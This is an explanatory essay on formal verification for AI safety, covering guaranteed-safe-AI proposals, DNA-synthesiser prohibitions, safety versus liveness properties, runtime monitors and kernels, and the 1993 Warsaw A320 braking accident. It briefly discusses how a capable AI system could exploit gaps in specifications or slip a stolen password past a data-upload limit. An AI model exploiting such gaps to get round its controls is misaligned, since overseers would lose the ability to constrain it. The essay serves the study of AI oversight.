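# Narrow safety properties versus full functional correctness in AI verification

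## The claim that prohibitions are easier to get right

In formal verification, engineers write a precise mathematical model of a system, such as a program, chip, communication protocol or aircraft controller. They then specify what they require of the system and try to prove that the model satisfies the specification. A proof covers every input the model allows, rather than only those that testers thought to try, so the method appeals to people who worry about AI systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

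In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes a process in which a human writes a specification and an AI writes a program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, which takes about 300 lines of Python, then confirms that the proof is valid. Nobody has to read the program or the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Finding proofs is also getting easier. Tegmark reported that by November 2025, the success rate of AI tools at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The human still has to get the specification right, because the checker only confirms that the program meets it.

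Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring that no item in the output come before a smaller one. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has no items in the wrong order. A proof checker would accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program loses the user's data. To rule this out, the specification needs a second clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each. If the clause required only that the same values occur in both lists, the program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both clauses, the specification completely describes what the program should do on every permitted input, and a program that satisfies it has what computer scientists call full functional correctness.

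The empty list is a small case of specification failure, in which a system meets its written specification but still does harm because the specification was wrong or incomplete. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?") in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials. A proof answers the first question but not the second.

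Advocates of formally verified AI know this, and many of them propose proving only that a system never does certain bad things, rather than that it does everything it should. They hope that a short list of prohibitions, each of the form "the system never does X", is easier to state correctly than a full specification. The form alone doesn't guarantee correctness, since the one-clause sorting specification was also a prohibition, but the case for prohibitions rests on more than their form.

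### Guaranteed safe AI and its ladder of specifications

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the programme its name and its usual architecture, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

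Suppose an AI proposes valve settings for a pressurised tank. The world model describes how the pressure responds to the valves, the safety specification requires that the pressure never exceeds a limit, and the verifier accepts a setting only with a proof that the pressure will stay below that limit. The verifier can also accept a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI itself can remain a black box. But any such proof is only relative to the world model. If the model assumes that valves never stick, the proof doesn't cover cases where one does. An assumption like this, about the world outside the system, is called an environment assumption.

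"Safety" here has its everyday sense, broader than the technical one in formal methods. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange possible safety specifications on a ladder:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: a specification in natural language, which a black-box AI interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly tractable to express.
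- Level 4: a specification in logic whose terms rest on neural networks that have learned human concepts.
- Level 5: a specification composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort to express.
- Level 7: a specification that completely encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts.

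Level 3 covers prohibitions that engineers already prove, such as that a robot avoids collisions or that a controller keeps a drone inside a safe region. Level 6 would include a rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed". This can be stated in English as briefly as a Level 3 rule, but "cause" and "harm" are hard to define. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions without settling the matter. Much of the difference between Levels 3 and 6 is in their predicates, the conditions within a rule that must be judged true or false. Level 7 differs in kind, since it is the nearest equivalent of full functional correctness for a system that accepts almost any input.

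The ladder ranks specifications by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. Level 3 therefore ranks well below Level 6, and choosing Level 3 is a bet that a correct modest specification is worth more than an incorrect ambitious one. The ladder also does not quite match the distinction between narrow and full specifications. The full specification of sorting, for example, has two clauses and no terms that are hard to define, so it would be easier to write than many prohibitions.

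### The case in four premises

The proponents make their case in several places and not always in the same words. It comes down to four premises:

1. A prohibition says less than a full specification, so there is less to get wrong.
2. A prohibition can err on the side of caution.
3. People can read a prohibition and audit it.
4. A feasible list of prohibitions covers the harms that matter.

The first is implicit in the description of Level 3, and Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to stating it when they list early targets that need no complex specification: machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. Nora Ammann, a co-author, stated it explicitly in a reply to critics. Ammann would mark regions of a system's possible states as acceptable or unacceptable for a particular context of use, and specify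 performance separately. For the tank, engineers would write the forbidden pressures in one document and the production target in another. Nobody has to write down human preferences in full, and a mistake about the target spoils a batch without bursting the tank. If a simpler backup controller is available, engineers can prove even less: only that the main controller never puts the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it. Writing the rule for the whole system instead of its parts can also help.

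For the second premise, Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Ammann applies the same idea to the world model. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 is inexact, but it can still be true and good enough for a proof. This approach is called conservative over-approximation, which means forbidding or modelling more than is necessary so that every real danger is included. The drawback is that the rule is too strict and forbids some acceptable behaviour. The second premise is that this is better than a rule that is too weak and permits harmful behaviour.

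Erring on the side of caution makes sense only if the system has some harmless way of refusing. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss shutting systems down. Nobody can safely disable the controller of a self-driving car while the car is moving, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Some machines may have no safe way to refuse until somebody builds one.

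The third premise is as much about politics as engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that outsiders and regulators can inspect a concrete specification, discuss it and object to it, and that parties who distrust one another can all check the same certificate, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties. Ammann contrasts this with language models that companies train on a written set of principles, where it is unclear how the text turns into behaviour. This seems right, but an auditor could have read and agreed with every word of the one-clause sorting specification without noticing the missing clause.

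The fourth premise is the boldest, and its supporters differ in how much of it they accept. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier paper on provably safe systems in 2023, came closest to accepting all of it. They advised anyone who wants an artificial general intelligence that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons to impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. Ammann accepts less, arguing that the approach suits domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. On this view, coverage would come from combining many narrow applications.

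Dalrymple and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that prohibitions are easier to get right. Engineers who cannot define "harm" can often find a proxy that tracks it well in ordinary conditions, but the proxy may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for systems that are strong at planning. Shortening a rule leaves its author less text to check, but it does not reduce the number of gaps a capable system can find.

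### Counting clauses

A simple calculation supports the first premise. Suppose a specification has n clauses and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a short list of five clauses has about a 95% chance of being entirely right (0.99^5), while a long specification of 200 clauses has about a 13% chance (0.99^200).

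The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often are not. Clauses share words, and if the writer has misunderstood a word, every clause that uses it is wrong. If the clauses were either all correct or all wrong, a specification with 200 of them would be correct with probability 99%, the same as a single clause. Correlation can therefore make a long specification much more likely to be correct. It makes little difference to a short one, because five clauses with a 1% chance of error each are all correct with a probability between 95% and 99%, however the errors are correlated.

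It also assumes that every clause is equally hard to get right. This is a more serious problem, because a long list of routine conditions can be safer to write than a short list with one difficult condition. Suppose one of the five prohibitions depends on the meaning of "harm" and has a 30% chance of being wrong, while the other four each have a 1% chance. The chance that all five are right is then 0.7 × 0.99^4, or about 67%. For two hundred routine clauses, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is about 82%.

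The formula also leaves out missing clauses. The one-clause sorting specification scores 99% and the two-clause version 98%, even though the one-clause version lets the empty list through. Deleting a clause always raises the score, and a specification with no clauses scores 100%, so the score alone can't show whether a specification is good. The chance of a missing clause needs its own estimate, and it is hard to see how to make one, since there is no list of unwritten clauses to sample.

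Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to errors in the world model. They note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will obey its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1% and 200 steps, that guarantees only a 13% chance of obeying even a single prohibition. This is a lower bound, and the actual probability may be much higher. Still, having fewer rules doesn't reduce the number of steps over which the world model has to be accurate.

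### A DNA synthesiser that refuses

Dalrymple and colleagues include "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early targets. A DNA synthesiser builds DNA to order from a sequence that the user supplies. It seems ideal for a prohibition because the machine does one thing, the harm to avoid is grave, and a refusal usually causes no more than a delay. But no computer can simply look up whether a sequence is dangerous, so a designer has to replace "dangerous" with a property that is easier to check. The discussion around the paper contains three candidates.

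The simplest way to specify that a DNA synthesis machine must never make a pathogen is to list forbidden sequences. The machine checks each order against the list and refuses any match. Engineers can prove that it never makes a listed sequence, and it will refuse very few harmless orders. But the list contains only the sequences its compilers knew about and thought to include. The machine will make a dangerous sequence that isn't listed, and the proof will still hold, because it doesn't establish that the list covers every pathogen.

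Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, and says that he and Tegmark never intended a system for automatically deciding which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically. The machine would make only sequences with a valid signature, and its hardware would erase its own keys if anybody tampered with it. The theorem would then be about signatures, which are easy to define precisely, and the machine would refuse any sequence the board had never seen. This would hinder research, because harmless new sequences would have to wait for the board's approval. The proof doesn't cover the board's biological judgement, so it would still hold if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake. A committee may well be the best place for that judgement, and committees already make such decisions for high-risk laboratories.

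Ammann's proposal keeps the judgement inside the model and makes it cautious. A virus has to enter human cells before it can infect anyone, so the system would check whether any protein that a sequence codes for could help a virus do this, and would refuse the sequence unless none could. It would not need to predict how ill people would become. This is an attractive use of conservative over-approximation, because entry is necessary for infection but far from sufficient for disease. Ammann concedes that the test is too hard for present-day science, and that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies and flag many sequences with medical uses. A second stage might recover some of the useful sequences by refusing only those flagged sequences that no antibody could neutralise.

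The test for cell entry doesn't detect harm by other routes, such as toxicity, although Dalrymple and colleagues include toxic substances as well as pathogens in their worked example. The rule's caution also depends on the model of how proteins interact. If that model omits an interaction, the rule becomes too weak even though its wording stays the same.

The paper's worked example is not a pure prohibition either. It requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make harmful substances, and also to identify and accept sequences that are good for human health. The second requirement is understandable, because a synthesiser that refuses every order satisfies any prohibition, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. But it requires knowing what is beneficial, which is the kind of question prohibitions were supposed to avoid.

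Critics took the DNA proposal to be far more ambitious than a list. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that verify that a sequence is safe for humans, and compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson, in a critique of the programme, argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate the virus and a complete human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. David Manheim objected that Dickson was attacking a grander proposal than the real one, which was only meant to determine whether someone is using a synthesiser to make something harmful. The paper's own wording is "certain pathogens".

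Manheim and Dickson can both cite the text in support. The passage about early targets is as narrow as Manheim says, but the worked example Dickson quotes calls for a system that can verify, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound, which is not narrow. Dickson argues persuasively that nobody can now prove a sequence harmless to humans in general. It does not follow that every such proof is useless, because a sufficient condition for refusing a sequence does not require a simulated body, and a signature check requires no biology. The narrow proposal survives the criticism by giving up the promise to cover dangerous DNA in general, which was the fourth premise.

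### Short rules about a large world

Hatfield-Dodds has a more general complaint, despite liking the tools. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software library with about a million users that searches for inputs that make a program break a stated property. The talk distinguishes four levels: properties that should always or never hold, a specification of what the system does, the implementation, and reality. Errors can enter at each gap between them. Hatfield-Dodds says that with a proof relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world.

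Dickson illustrates the last gap with the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such objections that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but making the assumptions explicit does not make them true.

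Hypothesis is some evidence for the first premise. Its users state a few properties and check them against the code without writing a full specification, and many programmers evidently find this worthwhile. But those properties are mostly about the users' own programs, which is an important limit on this evidence.

A commenter on Dickson's critique, a self-described proponent of proof-carrying code, pointed out that some prohibitions are hard even to state. A programmer can prove that a piece of C code has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors at once in opposite directions. But it is unclear how anyone would write down, let alone prove, the requirement that the program never performs a sequence of innocent-looking interactions that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. A rule that the program never affects anything would cover this case,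 but it would also make the program useless. Any looser rule needs a description of all the ways in which the rest of the world can break.

Manheim's reply works here too, because the proponents meant the narrower questions, and a rule that a login must fail without credentials does not require a theory of the internet. But the comment shows why the length of a prohibition is a poor guide to its difficulty. "Never runs both motors in opposite directions" and "breaks nothing elsewhere on the internet" are about equally short, but the first refers to two variables inside the machine and the second to everything outside it. The first premise is convincing for rules about a few internal variables, but there is little reason to believe it for rules about everything outside the machine. Many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI would need rules of the latter kind.

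In 2025 Song and colleagues listed designs with guaranteed safety among their research priorities, and said the guarantees might apply to only some modules of a system. A prohibition is a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and they regard drawing such boundaries precisely as an unsolved problem, partly because the same laboratory protocol can serve a harmless experiment or a harmful one.

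Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, give a practical version of the proponents' claim. Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The ranking reflects what these experts think is worth doing and is not evidence that the properties are easy to state. The suggested rules mostly govern what happens inside computer systems. For example, agent A can communicate with agent B but not with agent C, or a process cannot upload more than a fixed amount of data to outside networks. Gekker and colleagues do not claim that such rules cover everything, but they argue that securing only the parts people can define formally still removes many of the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. They also warn against rules so restrictive that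 they prevent productive use.

This is a weaker and more believable fourth premise. But Gekker and colleagues introduce the method as a guarantee that systems "behave exactly as intended", which no proof can provide. In the upload limit example, a computer can count the bytes that leave a network, and engineers can prove that the count never exceeds the limit. A low limit helps a lot against the theft of a large model, because its files are enormous. However, a stolen password fits in a few bytes, so a system could send one out without breaking the limit.

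## What "never" means formally, and how it differs from full correctness

An upload limit is easy to police because a breach happens at a definite moment, when one byte too many leaves the network, and nothing later can undo it. Many rules that use the word "never" are not like this. Computer scientists distinguish the two kinds exactly, starting from a simple picture of what a system does.

### Runs and properties

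A state is a snapshot of everything in the model at one moment. For a lift, the state might include the car's position and speed, whether the doors are open, and the controller's input and output signals. A run is an infinite sequence of states, one for each step. If the lift stops permanently, the run repeats its final state for ever.

A property is a set of runs. "The doors are never open while the car is moving" is the set of all runs that contain no state with open doors and a moving car. A lift has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. A lift that obeys two rules produces only runs that are in both sets, so adding a rule means intersecting its set with the others.

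### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties. It deals with programs whose parts run at the same time and can interleave in far too many orders to test. Proving such a program correct involves proving both kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a lift's doors opening while it moves, and a liveness property states that something must happen, such as the lift eventually answering every call.

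Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition of liveness that became standard and set it beside a formal definition of safety. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and σᵢβ for a run that starts with those i states and then continues with β. P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Whenever a run breaks the rule, it does so by some definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, if a vehicle's doors must never open at full speed but do so at 10:04, the run has broken the rule even if the vehicle is driven carefully from 10:05.

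P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α:

∃β: αβ ∈ P

No finite history rules the property out. For example, waiting an hour for the lift does not refute "the lift eventually answers every call", because it could still come in the next minute.

Many requirements are neither. "The doors stay shut until the car reaches the floor, and the car does reach the floor" can fail through early opening or through never arriving. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but the argument also works in elementary terms:

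1. Given a property P, let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can still continue into some run in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P.
2. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside P̄. A run that belongs to both P̄ and L must then be in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite history α. If some continuation of α gives a run in P, that run is in L. If none does, every run that starts with α is outside P̄, and so is in L too.

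For the lift, P̄ forbids opening the doors early, and L adds that a lift that has not opened its doors early eventually arrives. P̄ is the strongest safety property that permits every run in P. Any other safety property that permits all of those runs must also permit every run in P̄, including those where the lift never arrives.

The theorem does not imply that one half is easy and the other hard. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For any property P, let A be the runs in which the car ends up parked at the bottom forever, and B the runs in which it ends up parked at the top forever. "P or A" and "P or B" are both liveness properties, because any history can still lead to either ending, and only the runs in P satisfy both.

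### Why a safety property need not be narrow

The definition does not limit how strong a safety property can be. The sorting program from earlier is partially correct if, whenever it stops, its output is the sorted version of its input. Partial correctness is a safety property because a violation is the event of stopping with the wrong output. It includes both clauses of the full sorting specification but does not guarantee that the program stops, so a program that loops forever is partially correct. Total correctness adds termination, which is a liveness property.

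Adding a deadline removes even that difference. "The program outputs the sorted list within ten seconds" fails at a definite moment, when ten seconds have passed without a correct list. So full functional correctness with a deadline is a safety property. Hardly anyone will wait forever for an answer, so most full specifications that matter in practice could include a deadline.

Some safety properties require an action. "Brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle" is a safety property because it has been violated once half a second passes after detection without braking. Computer scientists call such rules bounded response. Paul Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives the example of nuclear reactor software that must issue a shutdown command within a set interval after a sensor passes a critical threshold. Either rule can be rephrased with "never", as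 in "the car never lets half a second pass without braking after it detects an obstacle". But a controller that does nothing breaks both rules, so it helps little here to assume that a system can obey a prohibition by erring on the side of caution.

Conversely, a rule worded as a prohibition can be a liveness property, so a rule's wording is a poor guide to its formal type. "Nobody is ever locked out of the system for good" is a liveness property because any lockout might still end. Schneider discusses this example in *Enforceable Security Policies* and points out that setting a maximum wait, in seconds, turns it into a safety property.

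*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety more broadly, as what a program is allowed to do. In TLA, a logic Lamport invented, a complete description of an algorithm has three parts: the possible initial states, the permitted steps, and a liveness requirement. The permitted steps can take hundreds of lines, while the liveness requirement takes a few at most. The initial states and permitted steps together form a safety property, so safety can make up nearly all the text of a full specification.

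None of this refutes the proponents of guaranteed safe AI, since Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "safety" in its broader sense. In *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different engineering traditions handle critical systems, Rushby (1993) also warns that the technical term has no special connection with safety engineering. But a reader who moves between the two literatures could easily mistake results about safety properties for evidence that narrow rules are easy to state.

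### What the formal type makes easier

A finite record is enough to show that a system has violated a safety property. A test can catch a lift moving with its doors open, and an engineer can replay the log, but no finite log can prove that the lift will never answer a call.

Safety properties also have a standard method of proof, which uses invariants. An invariant is a statement that is true in every state of every run. An engineer can prove one without reasoning about whole runs, by showing that it is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

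Suppose the statement is "if the doors are open, the car is at rest". In a state where the car is moving and the doors are shut, but the controller has already signalled them to open, the statement is true but becomes false a moment later. The proof therefore fails, even if the real lift never enters that state. The engineer has to prove something stronger: "if the doors are open, or the controller has signalled them to open, then the car is at rest with its brake on". This works if the controller sends the signal only when the car is at rest with its brake on, and keeps the brake on until the doors have shut again. Computer scientists call a statement that stays true through every step in this way an inductive invariant. Finding it is often the difficult part, even when the original rule is short.

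Lamport's 1977 example has the same complication. One process puts messages into a buffer with a fixed number of places, and another takes them out. The rule is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. The program's counter is briefly out of date after a message goes in, so the invariant has to include which step each process has reached. The proof holds even if the computer runs only one of the two processes forever. Proving that a message eventually gets through requires assuming that this doesn't happen. Here the prohibition does need fewer assumptions, because its proof doesn't depend on how the computer divides its time between the processes.

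In the retrospective, Lamport notes that any safety property becomes an invariant if one adds variables that record enough of the past. For the braking rule, the extra variable is a timer that starts when the car detects an obstacle. Proving liveness requires a different sort of argument, usually based on a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of floors still to go.

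Safety properties also help when different companies build different parts. Suppose one company makes a door controller and proves that it satisfies its safety property at each step, provided the motor controller has satisfied its own at every earlier step. Another company makes the motor controller and proves the same about it, provided the door controller has satisfied its property at every earlier step. This reasoning is sound, although it looks circular, because any violation would require a first violation, and the two proofs rule that out. The same reasoning fails for "eventually" properties, because each part could wait forever for the other. Rushby describes a general theorem of this kind by Martín Abadi and Lamport. One of its highly technical conditions is that each part's assumptions about its surroundings are safety properties.

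### Monitors and kernels

Monitoring a system and stopping it in time may make a proof unnecessary. Schneider studied mechanisms that observe each step of a running system and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor can stop the system based only on what has happened so far, and no finite history is enough to violate a liveness property.

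A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce every safety property. If the rule is that nobody waits more than 30 seconds for access, halting the system would cause a violation, because time keeps passing while nobody gets access. Halting does work if the limit is counted in the system's own steps instead of seconds. The braking rule has the same problem as the 30-second rule, because switching off a car's computer does not stop the car. A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce more rules, but to enforce this one it would need braking logic, which would also have to be correct.

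One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if a send occurs in the second. The policy works only if the predicate "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system. Another policy forbids a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except delivering the service. A seller who takes the payment and then stops operating still complies. Schneider also notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one, and that in the extreme case the stricter policy permits no runs.

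The idea of putting the guarantee in a small trusted component predates this result. Designers of secure computers often build them around a kernel, a small program through which every sensitive operation must pass. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether kernels could enforce safety as well as security, and concluded that they can guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is doing something one should not, as opposed to failing to do something one should.

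Paul Ammann sets out the argument formally. Let op be the set of all operations, inside or outside the kernel, and op\* the set of all finite sequences of them. A kernel maintains a predicate P if

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

P must hold after any sequence of operations, including one chosen by an attacker. This requires the kernel to control every variable in P. In a lift, a small circuit could cut the power to the door motor unless the car is at rest. The engineers would then need to prove something only about the circuit, and could leave the lift's software unproved. For much the same reason, the AI can stay a black box in the guaranteed safe architecture.

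Ammann tried the idea on traffic lights, whose controllers can contain more than 10 megabytes of source code. The kernel ensures that two conflicting directions never both have a light other than red, that a light stays yellow for a minimum time before it turns red, and that conflicting directions stay red for a minimum time before a light turns green. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware device that checked for conflicts and short delays, but it required the same minimum everywhere, 2.6 seconds for the yellow and all-red periods together. The minimum was that low because drivers would not put up with long delays at every junction. If an engineer had decided that one approach needs four seconds of yellow and two of all-red, the hardware device would still accept a total of five seconds as safe. The kernel would reject it, because it has the figures for that junction.

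I find this a good advertisement for kernels, but the improvement came from better figures and not from better proofs.

Ammann also says that a kernel does not address whether the lights direct traffic as they should, although interrupting service at a junction is itself a safety concern. When the kernel refuses a command, traffic lights can at least fall back to flashing, which is tolerable.

### Idle lifts and secrets

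A lift that never moves satisfies the door rule, just as a synthesiser that rejects every order makes no pathogens. If the lift is empty, people just have to take the stairs, but any passengers inside are trapped without the rule being broken. The obvious fix is to add a second rule, such as "the doors open within ten seconds of the car stopping at a floor". This is still a safety property, but it requires the lift to do part of its job, and each such rule brings the list closer to a full specification.

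Secrecy causes a different problem, because it can't be checked by inspecting a single run. Suppose a hotel wants its lift never to reveal to people in the lobby whether anyone has visited the sixth floor. Someone in the lobby sees the lift arrive after 40 seconds. Whether this reveals anything depends on how long the lift would have taken in a different run, in which nobody had gone to the sixth floor.

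Security researchers call the general requirement non-interference, which means that the actions of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that this is not a property, defined as a set of runs, because whether one run is allowed depends on which other runs the system can produce. They define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs, so that a policy picks out acceptable systems instead of acceptable runs. Every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty and not a property of single runs. Some performance targets are also hyperproperties, such as an average response time under a second over all runs, although the same limit on the average within each run is a property of single runs.

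This difference matters because engineers often prove a rule about a rough design and then fill in the details, which removes some of the possible runs. Removing runs can't break a property of single runs, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies the policy that possible outputs are independent of secrets. If a programmer then makes the system always output the secret bit, the change only removes options, but it reveals the secret.

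Comparing several runs at once restores some of the advantages of safety properties. For certain secrecy policies, two finite runs are enough to show a violation if they look the same to an outsider at first and different later. Engineers can prove such policies with invariants over pairs of runs. But a monitor watches only one run, so it can enforce secrecy only by enforcing something stricter, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read a secret file.

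### Too strict and too weak

A rule's formal type doesn't determine whether it is the right rule. Let G be the set of acceptable runs and S the set of runs that the rule permits. The rule is too strict if S excludes some run in G, and too weak if S includes a harmful run. Some runs are neither acceptable nor harmful, such as one in which an empty lift never moves.

Here is the test applied to "the doors are never open while the car is moving":

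| Run | Judgement | Does the rule permit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops level with a floor and the doors open | Acceptable | Yes | Correct |
| The doors start to open as the car creeps the last few centimetres to the floor | Acceptable | No | Too strict |
| The car stops between floors and the doors open onto the shaft | Harmful | Yes | Too weak |
| The doors open at full speed | Harmful | No | Correct |
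| The empty car stands still for ever with its doors shut | Useless but harmless | Yes | Neither fault |

The second row is realistic, since some lifts do open their doors early to save time. So a ten-word rule is both too strict and too weak, and making it more cautious would fix only one of these faults. A better rule is "the doors are never open unless the car is within a few centimetres of a floor and moving no faster than a crawl". It handles all five rows correctly, but it needs a new predicate about position and two thresholds that somebody has to choose. It is still too strict if a rescue team needs to open the doors of a car stuck between floors.

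Nobody has written G down. If they had, they could use it as the specification. People can therefore apply the test only one run at a time, and only to runs that someone thinks of or that an accident reveals.

### From the rule to the machine

The door rule is about the car and its doors, but a controller has access only to signals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers write requirements, made this gap explicit in the 1990s. They separated the requirement R, which describes what people want in the world, from the specification M of the machine and the environment assumptions E. Their condition is that the assumptions and the specification together must imply the requirement:

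E ∧ M ⇒ R

Let R be the original door rule. A first attempt at M might be "the controller sends the open command only when the speed sensor reads zero". This does not imply R, because the car could start moving again with its doors open. A better M adds that the controller applies the brake before it sends the command and keeps it on until the door switch has shown the doors open and then shut again.

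M now implies R, but only under the assumptions in E. The speed sensor must read zero only when the car is at rest, the doors must open only on command, the door switch must read correctly, and the brake must hold the car. Although R is a short prohibition, it depends on these four assumptions about the world, any of which can be false.

Suppose the speed sensor counts turns of the motor, and the ropes slip. The car slides while the motor is still, so the sensor reads zero and the controller opens the doors while the car is moving. The controller has met its specification and the proof is correct, but E was false. Now suppose the sensor sticks and shows movement when the car is at rest. The doors stay shut, so both M and R hold, but the passengers cannot get out. A mismatch between a signal and the fact it was meant to indicate also delayed the braking of an airliner at Warsaw in 1993.

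The condition helps locate a specification failure. R may be too strict or too weak, E may be false, or M may not be enough to ensure R. A proof that E and M imply R rules out only the last.

### Proofs about situations that never arise

A proof can also succeed but be useless because it is vacuous, meaning that the situation its rule covers never arises in the model. Suppose the rule is "whenever the car is standing between floors, the doors are shut", and the engineer's model of the lift has no way for the car to stop between floors. The rule is then true in the model whatever the doors do. The engineer could also prove, in the same model, that the doors are open whenever the car is standing between floors. A real lift does stop between floors in a power cut, and the proof gives no assurance that its doors will be shut.

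Contradictory assumptions have the same effect on a larger scale. If no run satisfies everything in E, then E and M together imply every requirement, including the opposite of the one the engineer wanted.

Ilan Beer and colleagues, who routinely verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of the formulas they checked passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure reflects one group's experience with early runs, so it may not hold elsewhere.

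Beer and colleagues detected vacuous passes automatically by checking whether part of a formula could change without affecting the result. When a pass was not vacuous, their method could also produce a sample run in which the situation the rule covers arose and the rule held. This is especially useful for prohibitions, because otherwise a proof that something never happens gives an engineer no example to look at.

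## Braking held back by a safety rule: Warsaw 1993 and Tempe 2018

An airliner slows down after landing mainly with its wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. On the Airbus A320, computers control when the spoilers and reversers can deploy. On 14 September 1993, they kept both locked for nine seconds while a Lufthansa A320 ran along a wet runway in Warsaw.

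Flight 2904 from Frankfurt carried 64 passengers and six crew. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport. The control tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, but by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10.

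The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h). The nose wheel followed three seconds later. The left main wheels registered contact only after nine seconds, 1,525 metres along the runway. Meanwhile, the pilot pressed the brake pedals, got no response and asked the other pilot to help. Once the left wheels were down, the spoilers and reversers began to work, and the wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning up, followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat died on impact, and a passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

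### Why the devices stayed locked

The computers released each device only under certain conditions:

- Ground spoilers: either the shock absorbers on both main legs were under compression, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers: the shock absorbers on both main legs were under compression. Wheel speed did not count.

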